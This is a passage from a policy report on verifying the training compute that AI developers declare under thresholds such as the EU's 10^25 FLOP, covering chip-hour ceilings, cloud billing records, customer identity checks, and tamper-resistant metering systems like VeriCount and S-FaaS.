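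A dishonest developer could exploit this by declaring half the true number of parameters and recalculating its utilisation to match. Both estimates would then fall by half and still agree. The only sign would be low utilisation, perhaps 20% instead of 40%, which is weak evidence because EngGPT2's developers reported 21% for an ordinary training run. An independent check would need a measurement from the chips or evidence of the model's true size.

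### A ceiling that needs no utilisation figure

A verifier can avoid the problem by assuming that every chip ran at its peak for every hour. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs

10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 2.81 million H100-hours.

If a complete record shows fewer hours, the developer can't have performed 10^25 operations on those chips in 16-bit arithmetic. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 100 days provide 2.4 million chip-hours, too few to reach the threshold.

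This limit depends on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers, the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and at that rate 10^25 FLOP takes only 1.40 million chip-hours. The Commission's guidelines count operations equally at any precision. Unless the verifier can establish which format the developer used, it has to apply the lower limit, which the 1,000 chips in the example would pass after 58 days.

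A verifier could tighten the limit by using a rate that chips reach in practice. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion FLOP/s as the maximum achievable rate for 16-bit matrix multiplication on an H100. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 3.50 million chip-hours. At the theoretical peak, Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B could have produced 1.10 × 10^26 operations, so the record wouldn't rule out a run above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the practical rate, they could have produced at most 8.8 × 10^25, which would rule it out. However, better software might exceed the practical rate, which is a test result, so the theoretical peak is the safer basis for a legal finding.

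A record above the limit doesn't show that a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 70B used 7.0 million H100-hours, two and a half times the 16-bit limit of 2.81 million, but its estimated compute is below 10^25 FLOP. At utilisation of 20% to 60%, any total between about 4.7 million and 14 million H100-hours is consistent with a run on either side of the threshold. The 16,384-chip cluster that Meta used would exceed the limit in just over a week. The limit is most useful for clearing small developers, or for showing that one modest cluster couldn't have produced a very large model by itself.

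The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar calculation that multiplies chip-days by peak performance, and suggests that companies use hardware-based estimates to decide which models need more precise ones.

When a developer also publishes its token count, the same calculation gives a maximum model size. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) lists about 25,147 H200 chip-hours for a training phase of 974 billion tokens. The H200 has the same arithmetic peak as the H100, so the phase used at most 9.0 × 10^22 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by six and by the number of tokens gives a maximum of about 15 billion active parameters. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the model would have between 3 billion and 9 billion. A claim of 30 billion would have been inconsistent with the published chip-hours and token count.

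### Repeated calculations

Chips can also perform operations that don't belong in the declared total, such as repeated calculations. During the forward pass, a chip stores intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. These can fill its memory when text sequences are long or the chip processes many at once. Nvidia's *Activation Recomputation* describes the usual remedy, which is to store some activations and recalculate the others when they are needed.

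Recalculating everything adds another forward pass, so each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six. The training-time formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a factor of eight instead of the simple compute formula's six. The chips then perform a third more operations than the developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example with a higher ratio, in which a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

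The extra work can be much smaller with the method in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), which recalculates only part of the attention step. The added share is roughly the sequence length divided by six times the model's width (the number of values representing each token). For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384 and 8,192-token sequences, that is about 8%. Meta avoided recomputation altogether at this sequence length by managing memory carefully.

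Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputation from training compute. The Forum excludes it because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The exclusion makes declarations harder to check against physical measurements, which include recomputation. A developer that recomputes everything and correctly declares 10^25 FLOP will appear to have used 1.33 × 10^25. Another developer that recomputes nothing could spend 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on a second model and falsely attribute that work to recomputation.

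Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation leaves out repeated work, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes it. With full recomputation, hardware utilisation of 50% corresponds to model utilisation of 37.5%, so a developer that reports a percentage should state which measure it used.

Recomputation doesn't weaken the ceiling, because repeated operations also take chip time. A verifier who could confirm that a developer recomputed everything could set a tighter ceiling, since 10^25 countable operations would then need at least 3.74 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic.

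### Which hours belong to a model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that it had trained its DeepSeek-V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak rate for this kind of arithmetic. Erben and colleagues report a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would use that many chip-hours in about 57 days. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter-based estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

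The chip-hours alone give a much less certain answer. At the 16-bit peak, 2.788 million chip-hours could have produced at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. But DeepSeek performed most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the ceiling is 2.0 × 10^25. Without the model's details, the published hours don't rule out a run above the threshold.

DeepSeek's total covers the main training run, an extension to longer texts, and fine-tuning, but excludes earlier research and experiments. Two smaller projects show how much such work can add. *LinMix* (2026) reports about 34,000 GPU-hours for its published experiments and estimates 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a project to create artificial training data used 16,044 H100-hours, of which 6,144.6 went into producing the final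 dataset. The table applies these projects' ratios to DeepSeek's total as an illustration, not an estimate of what DeepSeek actually used.

| Hours included | H800-hours | Ceiling in 16-bit (FLOP) | Ceiling in 8-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 2.788 million | 0.99 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| With other work in the same ratio as *LinMix* | 4.18 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
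| With other work in the same ratio as *It's All Training* | 7.28 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

If the extra hours were all exploratory research, DeepSeek could leave them out, and its declaration would still be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cloud provider's meter would record all 4.18 million or 7.28 million hours. To reconcile the record with the declaration, the verifier would need the developer to identify which jobs were research.

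Failed runs are harder to classify. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum exclude discarded branches (versions of the model that the developer abandoned). The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention a main run that fails, but its general rule counts computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Under that rule, an abandoned run would probably not count if the developer restarted from scratch. If the developer resumed from a copy saved halfway through, the first half would count because it contributed to the final model.

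Developers don't all count the same chip-hours. The October 2026 report leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries, but its figure for training on long texts is the total time allocated on the cluster, including startup and recovery from failures, so adding up the entries in its table mixes two definitions. The developer also started from an existing model, and under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to produce that model counts toward the cumulative total. Those hours could be in another company's records from years before.

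Developers must also decide whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out if other models could reuse the data. The Commission counts it only for private synthetic data, because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. It also excludes the computation used to train a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer transfers to a new one. DeepSeek used an internal reasoning model to write some of V3's fine-tuning examples, and its published total has no separate entry for generating them.

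This omission is unlikely to change whether V3 reaches the threshold. Generating text needs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token. To add the 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP that separates V3 from the threshold, a model with 37 billion active parameters would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times the number in V3's training set.

A developer can also generate data on machines it doesn't control. *It's All Training* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce examples for training its auxiliary models and excluded that work from its GPU-hours. The computation ran on Google's hardware, so the project's own cluster records contain no chip-hours for it.

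## Cloud billing records as evidence: proposals in Europe and the United States

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider that owns them has its own record of the chip-hours. A regulator with access to that record would not have to rely on the developer's account alone. Since 2023, researchers in Europe and the United States have proposed several uses for such records, ranging from keeping them in case of an investigation to converting the chip-hours into FLOP and sending the totals to a government agency.

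### Record keeping and verification

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to help regulate AI much as banks help prevent money laundering. Banks identify their customers, keep records of transactions and look into suspicious ones. A cloud provider would likewise record how much computing each customer used. This would add little work for the provider, which already collects most of the data for its own purposes. A government could request the records after an incident or when it suspected a violation.

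Verification would take more work, because the provider would have to compare its records with what the customer had declared and refer any inconsistency to the regulator. In one example from Heim and colleagues, a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large model that it would have to report. Chip-hours alone can't show whether this is true, because both workloads could use the same number. The provider would also need to know which machines were exchanging data, since machines working on the same training run have to communicate.

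Heim and colleagues suggest that providers spot-check less risky activities and continuously monitor riskier ones. They compare investigations of suspicious cases to selective tax audits. Providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

### What cloud providers can see

To find out what data cloud providers hold, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small companies and conducted six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data into five categories.

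| Category | Examples | Already collected? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Highly difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, by changing the job, probably at a cost in performance |
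| Node (a single machine) | How busy the chips and their memory are | By some providers | Yes, by changing the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Unclear |

Billing data is hard for the customer to alter because the provider creates it. A customer can't use 10,000 chips until the provider's systems allocate them, and those systems also record when the customer returns them. Similarly, a render farm's customers can choose what to run on a rented machine but can't change the farm's clock. However, the customer supplies its own name and address, so a billing record is better evidence of how many chip-hours an account used than of who controlled it.

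The judgement that billing data is hard to alter applies only to customers. A provider could alter its own records, and Heim and colleagues found that no major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating machines, measuring use and preparing invoices. As with the GHz-hour, a verifier would also need to know what the billed unit measures. Providers bill some machines by the second or the hour, but customers can also reserve machines for days or months. A customer that reserves 1,000 chips for 90 days may be billed for 2.16 million chip-hours even if the chips were idle for half that time.

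An appendix to the proposal lists more detailed readings. Some chips have performance counters that record how many operations they carry out in each number format. These would measure the work directly and show whether a job used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which can change the upper limit on a run's compute by a factor of two. But providers don't usually collect such detailed data on individual customers, and Heim and colleagues think they would need to explain the practice clearly in their terms of service.

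The counters are also hard to read on "bare-metal" machines, where the customer controls all the software. This is like renting a machine from a render farm and installing everything yourself. The provider still controls the network and can measure electricity use, but electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

The appendix also includes changes to a model's parameters in the chip's memory, which would be better evidence of training. The parameters change during training but not when the model answers users' questions. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently observe these changes.

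### An upper limit on any single run

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computation a customer used. The theoretical method uses the billing record and the chips' peak rate. The empirical method uses measurements such as performance counters, and is more precise because it can exclude time when the chips were idle. Both methods give only an upper limit for any single training run, because a customer may have split its computation among several jobs.

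Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 100 days, or 9.6 million chip-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The counters recorded 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. If the customer's largest model accounted for half of that, its training compute was 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer didn't have to notify the Commission. The remaining uncertainty is about which job each operation belonged to, so more accurate counters wouldn't help.

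An upper limit on a customer's compute is more useful for triggering warnings. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) propose that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of a compute threshold. A customer that reached the threshold would have to pass an identity check or lose access. They support a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which takes at least 28.1 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic. A provider that assumed peak performance would issue the warnings at about 14.0 million and 22.5 million H100-hours.

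Uses other than training would set off some alarms. A company that used 10,000 H100s to answer users' questions would reach 28.1 million chip-hours after 117 days, having spent about $140 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assume. An identity check is a small burden for a customer of that size, so a false alarm does little harm. But the same evidence would be too weak to justify fining a company for failing to report a training run.

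Heim and Egan also argue that a provider would notice a very large run anyway. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take about 48,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and cost around $350 million. When they wrote, customers who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and providers often designed large clusters for a particular customer. The argument is weaker for the EU threshold, which a developer could reach in the same period with about a tenth as many chips.

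### Testing the tenfold rule

Erben and colleagues describe two ways for the EU to check a declared figure. The first doesn't involve the cloud provider. The EU would compare the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates and treat a gap of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance.

This tenfold rule is lenient, because honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. If a developer used as many chip-hours as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, at 41% utilisation, the hardware-based estimate would be 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could understate the model's size so that the other estimate came to 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The gap would be fivefold, and the rule would not take effect unless the hardware-based estimate exceeded 9 × 10^25.

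Lowering the limit to two would catch this case but also some honest developers. A wrong assumption about utilisation can produce a gap above two, sometimes above ten, without dishonesty, as with Llama 3.1 8B and, apparently, the Commission's small language model. A regulator would do better to ask questions when the gap exceeds two, and to treat a gap above ten as a strong reason to investigate rather than as proof. Erben and colleagues already suggest that the regulator could request a detailed justification of each estimate, including the figures behind it.

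They also acknowledge that comparing the estimates can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the information for both. In the example above, a dishonest developer could report fewer chip-hours to make the two estimates agree. A cloud provider's billing record would make this harder. If the record showed 30.84 million chip-hours, a declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would imply utilisation of about 8%. That is unusually low, although one phase of EngGPT2's training ran at 8%. The regulator still couldn't prove that the declaration was false, but it could ask the developer why utilisation was so low.

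### Obtaining the records in Europe

The second method in the study is to ask cloud providers what kind of jobs the developer ran and how large they were. Erben and colleagues think this is technically feasible. The main obstacles are that the EU's legal authority over cloud providers is unclear and that most data centres are outside Europe. The EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments, particularly the United States, to cooperate.

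The Commission has more power over developers, because the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from them wherever they train their models. It could ask a developer for its cloud invoices and usage reports, but only the provider could confirm that the developer's copies were genuine and complete.

Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary route in which the developer asks its provider for the records. This would partly solve this problem, although the provider could refuse. It would work best for a developer that had stayed below the threshold and wanted to prove it. A developer with something to hide would have no reason to take part, and the regulator couldn't infer much from its absence because the scheme would be voluntary.

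These routes add little independent evidence when the developer is also the cloud provider. Heim and colleagues propose that regulators inspect such companies directly, protect whistleblowers and possibly license the providers.

### The US proposal for reports twice a year

The most detailed plan for turning bills into compute figures comes from research on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, but companies in those countries may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" to check how much computation cloud providers supply to each customer. The reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, or to auditors it had approved.

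The provider would gather its allocation logs, billing or usage records for each customer, and any readings it had, such as utilisation or power draw. It would then calculate the FLOP for each job with the usual hardware-based formula, add up the figures and compare the sum with the customer's total billed chip-hours. Twice a year, it would submit a total for each customer, supported by billing and utilisation records. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only large customers in countries where the risk of prohibited use is high.

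A provider that couldn't measure utilisation could estimate it from power consumption or use a default value. With a default of 40%, every H100-hour would count as 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The reported total would then contain no more information than the chip-hours, and could be wrong by a factor of two or more for a particular customer. An auditor could use the supporting records to repeat the calculation with a different assumption.

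Comparing the total with the billed chip-hours would reveal arithmetic mistakes and missing jobs, but not a false bill, because both figures come from the provider. An independent auditor would offer some protection, but BIS has no system for accrediting one. Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors partly because the agency has a small budget and outdated technology.

The proposed reports suit export controls better than the AI Act. Avellar and Grunewald imagine a rule that lets a foreign cloud provider buy American chips only if it limits the computation it supplies to customers outside the United States. To enforce that limit, BIS would need to know each customer's total, but not how the customer divided it among jobs. A regulator checking a declaration under the AI Act needs to know the compute used for one model, and the customer's total gives only an upper limit on that.

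Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning the audits would provide useful assurance but a sophisticated adversary could evade them. The ratings are their judgement and aren't based on tests. They also note that some of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computation, so a report on the largest customers could miss them.

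### Whether any such duty is in force

Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law in force that requires cloud providers to routinely report their customers' training compute.

In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 to carry out the cloud-provider part of Executive Order 14110, a year before the order was rescinded. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026, with narrow exceptions. For example, Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in countries under a US arms embargo.

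The Remote Access Security Act, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as still under consideration in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced chips. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). In early December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export-control legislation as part of the annual defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

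The EU's AI Act requires developers to report training compute. Heim and colleagues note that a separate EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance. Those reports include a site's total energy consumption and data traffic, which are not enough to work out how much computation one customer used.

### When a developer uses several providers

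Developers may use more than one cloud provider for ordinary business reasons. Suppose a developer rents 2 million H100-hours from each of two companies. A 16-bit training run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.81 million hours, so a verifier that saw only one company's billing record might wrongly clear the developer. Together, the 4 million hours could have produced 1.4 × 10^25 operations. A verifier with both records would know that a run above the threshold was possible, but not whether the hours belonged to one run or to separate projects.

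A developer could also split up its work to avoid a threshold. Researchers call this "structuring", after breaking up bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. A provider can detect it fairly easily among its own data centres, but cannot see a customer's work elsewhere. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a high rate can be a sign of a large project even if the provider sees only part of it.

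They also argue that structuring is impractical for the most advanced models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, a developer would have to split the training of the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. This argument depends on the threshold keeping up with the industry. The EU threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, and by 2024 Llama 3.1 405B had already used about four times that much. A threshold that low gives much less protection, because a developer would need fewer providers and more companies could supply the chips.

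### Identity checks and pooled records

To combine records from several providers, a regulator would first have to establish which accounts belonged to the same developer. Account names may not be enough, because the developer may rent chips through subsidiaries or a front company. A reseller can cause the same problem even if nobody intends to hide anything, since the provider's record may name the reseller rather than the company that used the chips.

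The usual remedy is a "know your customer" check like those banks carry out. Heim and Egan want providers to identify the people or companies that ultimately own or control their large customers. For high-risk chip purchases, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect registration numbers, parent companies, shareholdings, the names of top executives and the intended use, and compare them with government lists of restricted companies. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for cloud providers in Europe.

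Avellar and Grunewald warn that commercial services for screening customers depend on databases that may be incomplete or out of date, and that a sophisticated adversary could buy a company whose business seems to justify heavy computing. But very few customers rent enough chips to train an advanced model, so a cloud provider could investigate each of its largest customers in detail, while banks have to check huge numbers of people.

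Once providers know who their customers are, they can pool their records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that each provider report large jobs to a central body, using identifiers instead of customers' names. That body would add up each customer's jobs and flag suspicious combinations for inspection. Seferis and Fist would rather investigate some innocent customers than miss a large training run, because they expect only a few companies to be involved.

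Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support the most advanced training, that all of them identify their customers and measure their use, and that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. Under these conditions, they find one case their method could miss, in which future techniques allow separate groups of machines to train a model while exchanging almost no data. The paper reasons through possible scenarios but does not test the method on real providers' records. The reporting it assumes is also far from being in place, since providers in the United States, Europe and China would have to send data to a common body or exchange it among themselves.

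To reduce how much information providers share, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both of their lists without revealing the rest. If each provider listed the customers approaching the threshold, the providers would learn only which customers were on more than one list. The lists would have to include customers well below the threshold, or they would miss a developer whose use was moderate at every provider. But a lower cut-off would also include more customers who have done nothing unusual.

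### Customer confidentiality

Researchers disagree about how much privacy customers would lose. Heim and Egan argue that monitoring chip-hours requires no trade-off because providers already have the information for billing, while Avellar and Grunewald call their own audits relatively invasive. The disagreement is partly about who receives the data. A customer may accept being invoiced from its provider's record of chip-hours but object if the provider sends that record to a government.

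Even a total of chip-hours can be commercially sensitive. A sudden increase could reveal that a company has started to train a new model, and the number of chips would suggest the model's scale. Sharing records among providers is especially delicate because some of the largest also develop AI models or have financial ties to companies that do. Google, for example, would have to avoid learning about a rival's training plans from another provider's records. Heim and Egan recommend that providers send usage statistics to the government without receiving any in return, which would also reduce the risk of breaking competition law.

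The detailed records that would best show what a customer was doing are also the most sensitive. Providers generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data without permission, unless maintaining the service or complying with the law requires it. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to code and data unacceptable. They would give regulators high-level usage figures on request and keep more detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. This is a reasonable compromise for a first check, but a provider that didn't collect the detailed data during training may have nothing more to offer investigators later.

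American providers that reported on European customers to the US government could be challenged in European courts, which have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A foreign government might also misuse its access to the reports to learn about another country's AI industry. To reduce this risk, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with the United States under an agreement.

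Confidential computing is a technical alternative that uses a protected area of a processor to hide code and data from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel processors support it. A customer could use it to prove a fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. Researchers had also done less work on proving how much compute training used than on auditing finished models.

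## Meters designed for parties that do not trust each other

A cloud bill is normally good evidence because the provider gains if the reading is too high and the customer gains if it is too low. If a provider bills 5 million chip-hours and the customer's own logs show 4 million, the customer will complain. If the provider records only 3 million, it loses revenue and has a reason to look for the missing million. Even honest companies need such checks. *VERICOUNT*, by Tople, Park and colleagues, mentions software bugs that gave Amazon's cloud customers free processor time and overcharged Rackspace's customers for storage. Early meters for shared processors could also attribute one customer's use to another.

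A regulator can't rely on this conflict of interest. A developer near the EU threshold wants a low reading, and its provider may want to keep a large customer happy. The provider still wants to be paid in full, but the two companies can misstate the price on the invoice as well as the hours. Four million H100-hours at $2 each cost the same as 2 million at $4, so a false invoice for 2 million hours at $4 would match the bank transfer. It would also put the developer below the 2.81 million hours that a 16-bit training run of 10^25 FLOP needs, and the regulator would wrongly clear it. A developer that owns its data centre doesn't need an accomplice, because it pays no provider that could object.

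An invoice is therefore weaker evidence for a regulator than for the customer who pays it. Computer scientists have designed meters that neither party can easily falsify, but they designed them for billing disputes. The meters guard against a provider that overcharges or a customer that underpays, and the designers usually assume that the two won't cooperate.

### ALIBI: a monitor beneath the provider's software

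Cloud providers often divide one physical machine into several virtual machines, each for a different customer. A program called a hypervisor decides how much processor time and memory each virtual machine gets. The provider controls the hypervisor, so it can falsify the usage figures.

ALIBI, which Chen, Maniatis and colleagues presented in 2013, runs a monitoring hypervisor underneath the provider's own. When the machine starts, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module records a fingerprint of the software that loads, so the customer can confirm that the expected monitor is in place. The monitor tracks the memory and processor cycles that each virtual machine receives, and the customer compares its report with the invoice.

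With ALIBI, the customer no longer has to trust the provider's hypervisor, but must trust the security chip and the monitor. The monitor is meant to be small because a short program is easier to check for mistakes. Tople and colleagues object that ALIBI's monitor includes the entire Linux kernel and its virtualisation software, KVM. Such software runs to millions of lines.

ALIBI's prototype tracked memory and processor cycles. Its readings are evidence of how much of each a virtual machine received, but they don't show that the customer asked for all of that work. A dishonest provider could run a second copy of the customer's program, and an accurate monitor would add the extra cycles to the customer's total.

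*Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting under a Vulnerable Hypervisor* (Jin, Seol and colleagues, 2015) describes a related design that avoids the extra layer. The design uses a special processor mode, normally reserved for emergencies such as overheating, to check at random moments which virtual machines hold the processor and memory. This sampling estimated the allocation with 99% to 100% accuracy and slowed the machine by 0.1% to 0.5%. But Jin and colleagues assume that the cloud company is honest and that the threat comes from hackers or individual administrators. A regulator checking a developer's own data centre can't assume that the developer is honest.

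### VeriCount: a meter inside the program

VeriCount moves the meter into the customer's program and runs both in an enclave, a protected area of memory that other software on the machine can't read or change. It uses SGX, Intel's enclave technology. The enclave protects the meter from the provider, but the customer's program now shares the same protected area and could tamper with the meter. VeriCount therefore has to guard against both parties:

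1. The customer and provider agree on prices, the number of times the provider may restart the program after a crash, and the longest time the operating system may take to answer a request.
2. The customer prepares the program with VeriCount's compiler. The compiler inserts calls to the meter and confines the program to its own part of the enclave.
3. A trusted checking program on the provider's side confirms that the customer hasn't removed these protections. If the check fails, the provider refuses to run the program.
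4. The program runs, and the chip attests to the customer that the right code is in the enclave. The meter counts processor time, data read and written, and network traffic.
5. Another trusted program compares the log with the provider's bill and signs a list of any discrepancies.

This arrangement also exposes several ways to inflate a bill that an outside monitor such as ALIBI's would miss.

| What a dishonest provider might do | How VeriCount exposes it |
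|---|---|
| Run extra copies of the program | Each copy has an identifier, and the customer won't recognise the extra ones |
| Process the same input again | Each input carries a secret number that the provider can't reproduce |
| Crash and restart the program | A counter in the hardware records the number of starts |
| Answer the program's requests slowly | The meter counts time outside the enclave separately, and the agreement limits it |

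Tople and colleagues tested VeriCount on one laptop with nine standard benchmark programs and a web server. On real SGX hardware, the benchmarks took an average of 3.62% longer than the same programs in an enclave without the meter. In a software simulation of SGX, the average was 16.03%. The hardware result is lower partly because enclaves themselves slow programs down, so the meter adds a smaller share of the running time.

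VeriCount's processor times for the benchmarks were within about a second of the operating system's. For the web server, the operating system recorded 16.12 seconds and VeriCount recorded only 5. The server spent most of its time waiting for requests outside the enclave, and VeriCount counts that time separately.

If both parties trust Intel's hardware and VeriCount's code, the reading is good evidence of what a particular program used. VeriCount adds only 542 lines to the code that they must trust, although Intel's supporting software has about 80,000. The design also assumes that the customer and provider won't collude, because they have "contradictory goals". That assumption is reasonable for billing, but a developer and provider who both wanted a low reading could run the training program without VeriCount. The check in step 3 protects the provider's income, and the provider can skip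 it.

A regulator could require a signed log for every large job. It would then need another way to find jobs that had no log.

### S-FaaS: timing a program that can be paused

Some cloud services run short programs, called functions, on request and charge for fractions of a second. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) presents a meter for these services. At the time, Google's service charged partly by the GHz-second, the processor's clock speed multiplied by the running time. A render farm's GHz-hour is 3,600 GHz-seconds.

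Timing a function inside an enclave is difficult because the operating system can pause it at any moment and resume it later without the function detecting the gap. With a simple timer, the customer would pay for the pause. VeriCount relies on a clock that Intel provides for enclaves, but Alder and colleagues reject that clock for this purpose because a program has to read it through the operating system, and a dishonest provider could delay the answer.

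S-FaaS instead uses two threads on the same processor core. A worker thread runs the function, while a timer thread counts in fixed steps, or ticks:

1. The worker places a marker in the area of memory where the processor would save the worker's state if something interrupted it.
2. The timer confirms that the marker is there, counts a set number of processor cycles, and adds one tick to the total.
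3. If the operating system pauses the worker, the processor saves the worker's state and overwrites the marker. This automatically cancels the unfinished tick and stops the count.
4. When the worker resumes, a short routine restores the marker, and the timer starts a new tick.

The total leaves out cancelled ticks and the short checks between ticks, so it is always slightly too low. Alder and colleagues deliberately made the reading a strict lower bound on the function's running time, so the customer never pays for time the function didn't use. The operating system can lower the reading further by pausing the timer while the worker continues, but a provider that bills by the reading has no reason to do this.

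A provider helping a developer stay under a threshold would have a strong incentive to underreport the computation used. A lower bound can't show that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, because that requires an upper bound. It can only show that the developer used at least a certain amount of computation, which would help confirm a company's claim about a very large run.

Both parties have to trust Intel's hardware and the S-FaaS code, including the interpreter that runs the function and isolates it from the meter. Alder and colleagues tested the system on a desktop-class processor with five JavaScript benchmarks. The average running time rose from 1.893 to 1.993 seconds, or 5.3%. With encryption and a signed receipt, the increase was 6.3%. These figures don't include the processing capacity used by the timer, which needs a second hardware thread for each function.

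In another test, S-FaaS gave a function increasing amounts of work, and the measured time rose in proportion, as it should. But with very short ticks of 630 cycles, the timer spent so much time on checks that the reading was noticeably too low. Because accuracy depends on tick length, S-FaaS includes the tick length in each signed reading.

### Attestation on AI chips

VeriCount and S-FaaS measured small programs on ordinary processors. Tople and colleagues reported that SGX machines reserved at most 128 MB of memory for enclaves. Llama 3.1 405B's parameters alone occupy 810 GB in 16-bit format. A meter for AI training would have to work on the GPUs themselves.

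Some GPUs can already produce signed statements about themselves, called attestations. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that attestation can confirm where software came from and that other users can't interfere with it, but doesn't reveal how a customer uses the chip. Nvidia's H100 has counters but no sealed log of its usage, and someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters' readings.

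Such a counter would be useful to a regulator only if the manufacturer built it so that the owner couldn't reset it. The chip would sign the running total together with its own identity and a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the owner couldn't submit an old reading. The verifier would still need a list of all the developer's chips.

The owner might also attack the chip physically. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite a cheap, practical attack on Nvidia's confidential computing mode. Nvidia's security guarantees exclude advanced physical attacks. That exclusion may be acceptable to a customer who rents a chip in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is a greater problem for a regulator, because a developer that owns its chips can keep them in its own laboratory for as long as it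 likes.

### Measuring a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for ways to detect GPU use that don't require trusting the chip or its host computer. A challenger sends the GPU a task with a random element, so the owner can't prepare the answer in advance, and measures how long the correct answer takes to arrive. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should take longer. The researchers tried four such tasks.

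| Task | What the GPU has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try many inputs until the result of a scrambling function falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory |
| Delay puzzle | Square very large numbers repeatedly, with each step depending on the last | General-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | The specialised units that do most AI arithmetic |
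| Memory test | Process a large block of random data stored on the GPU | Whether the block is still in the GPU's own memory |

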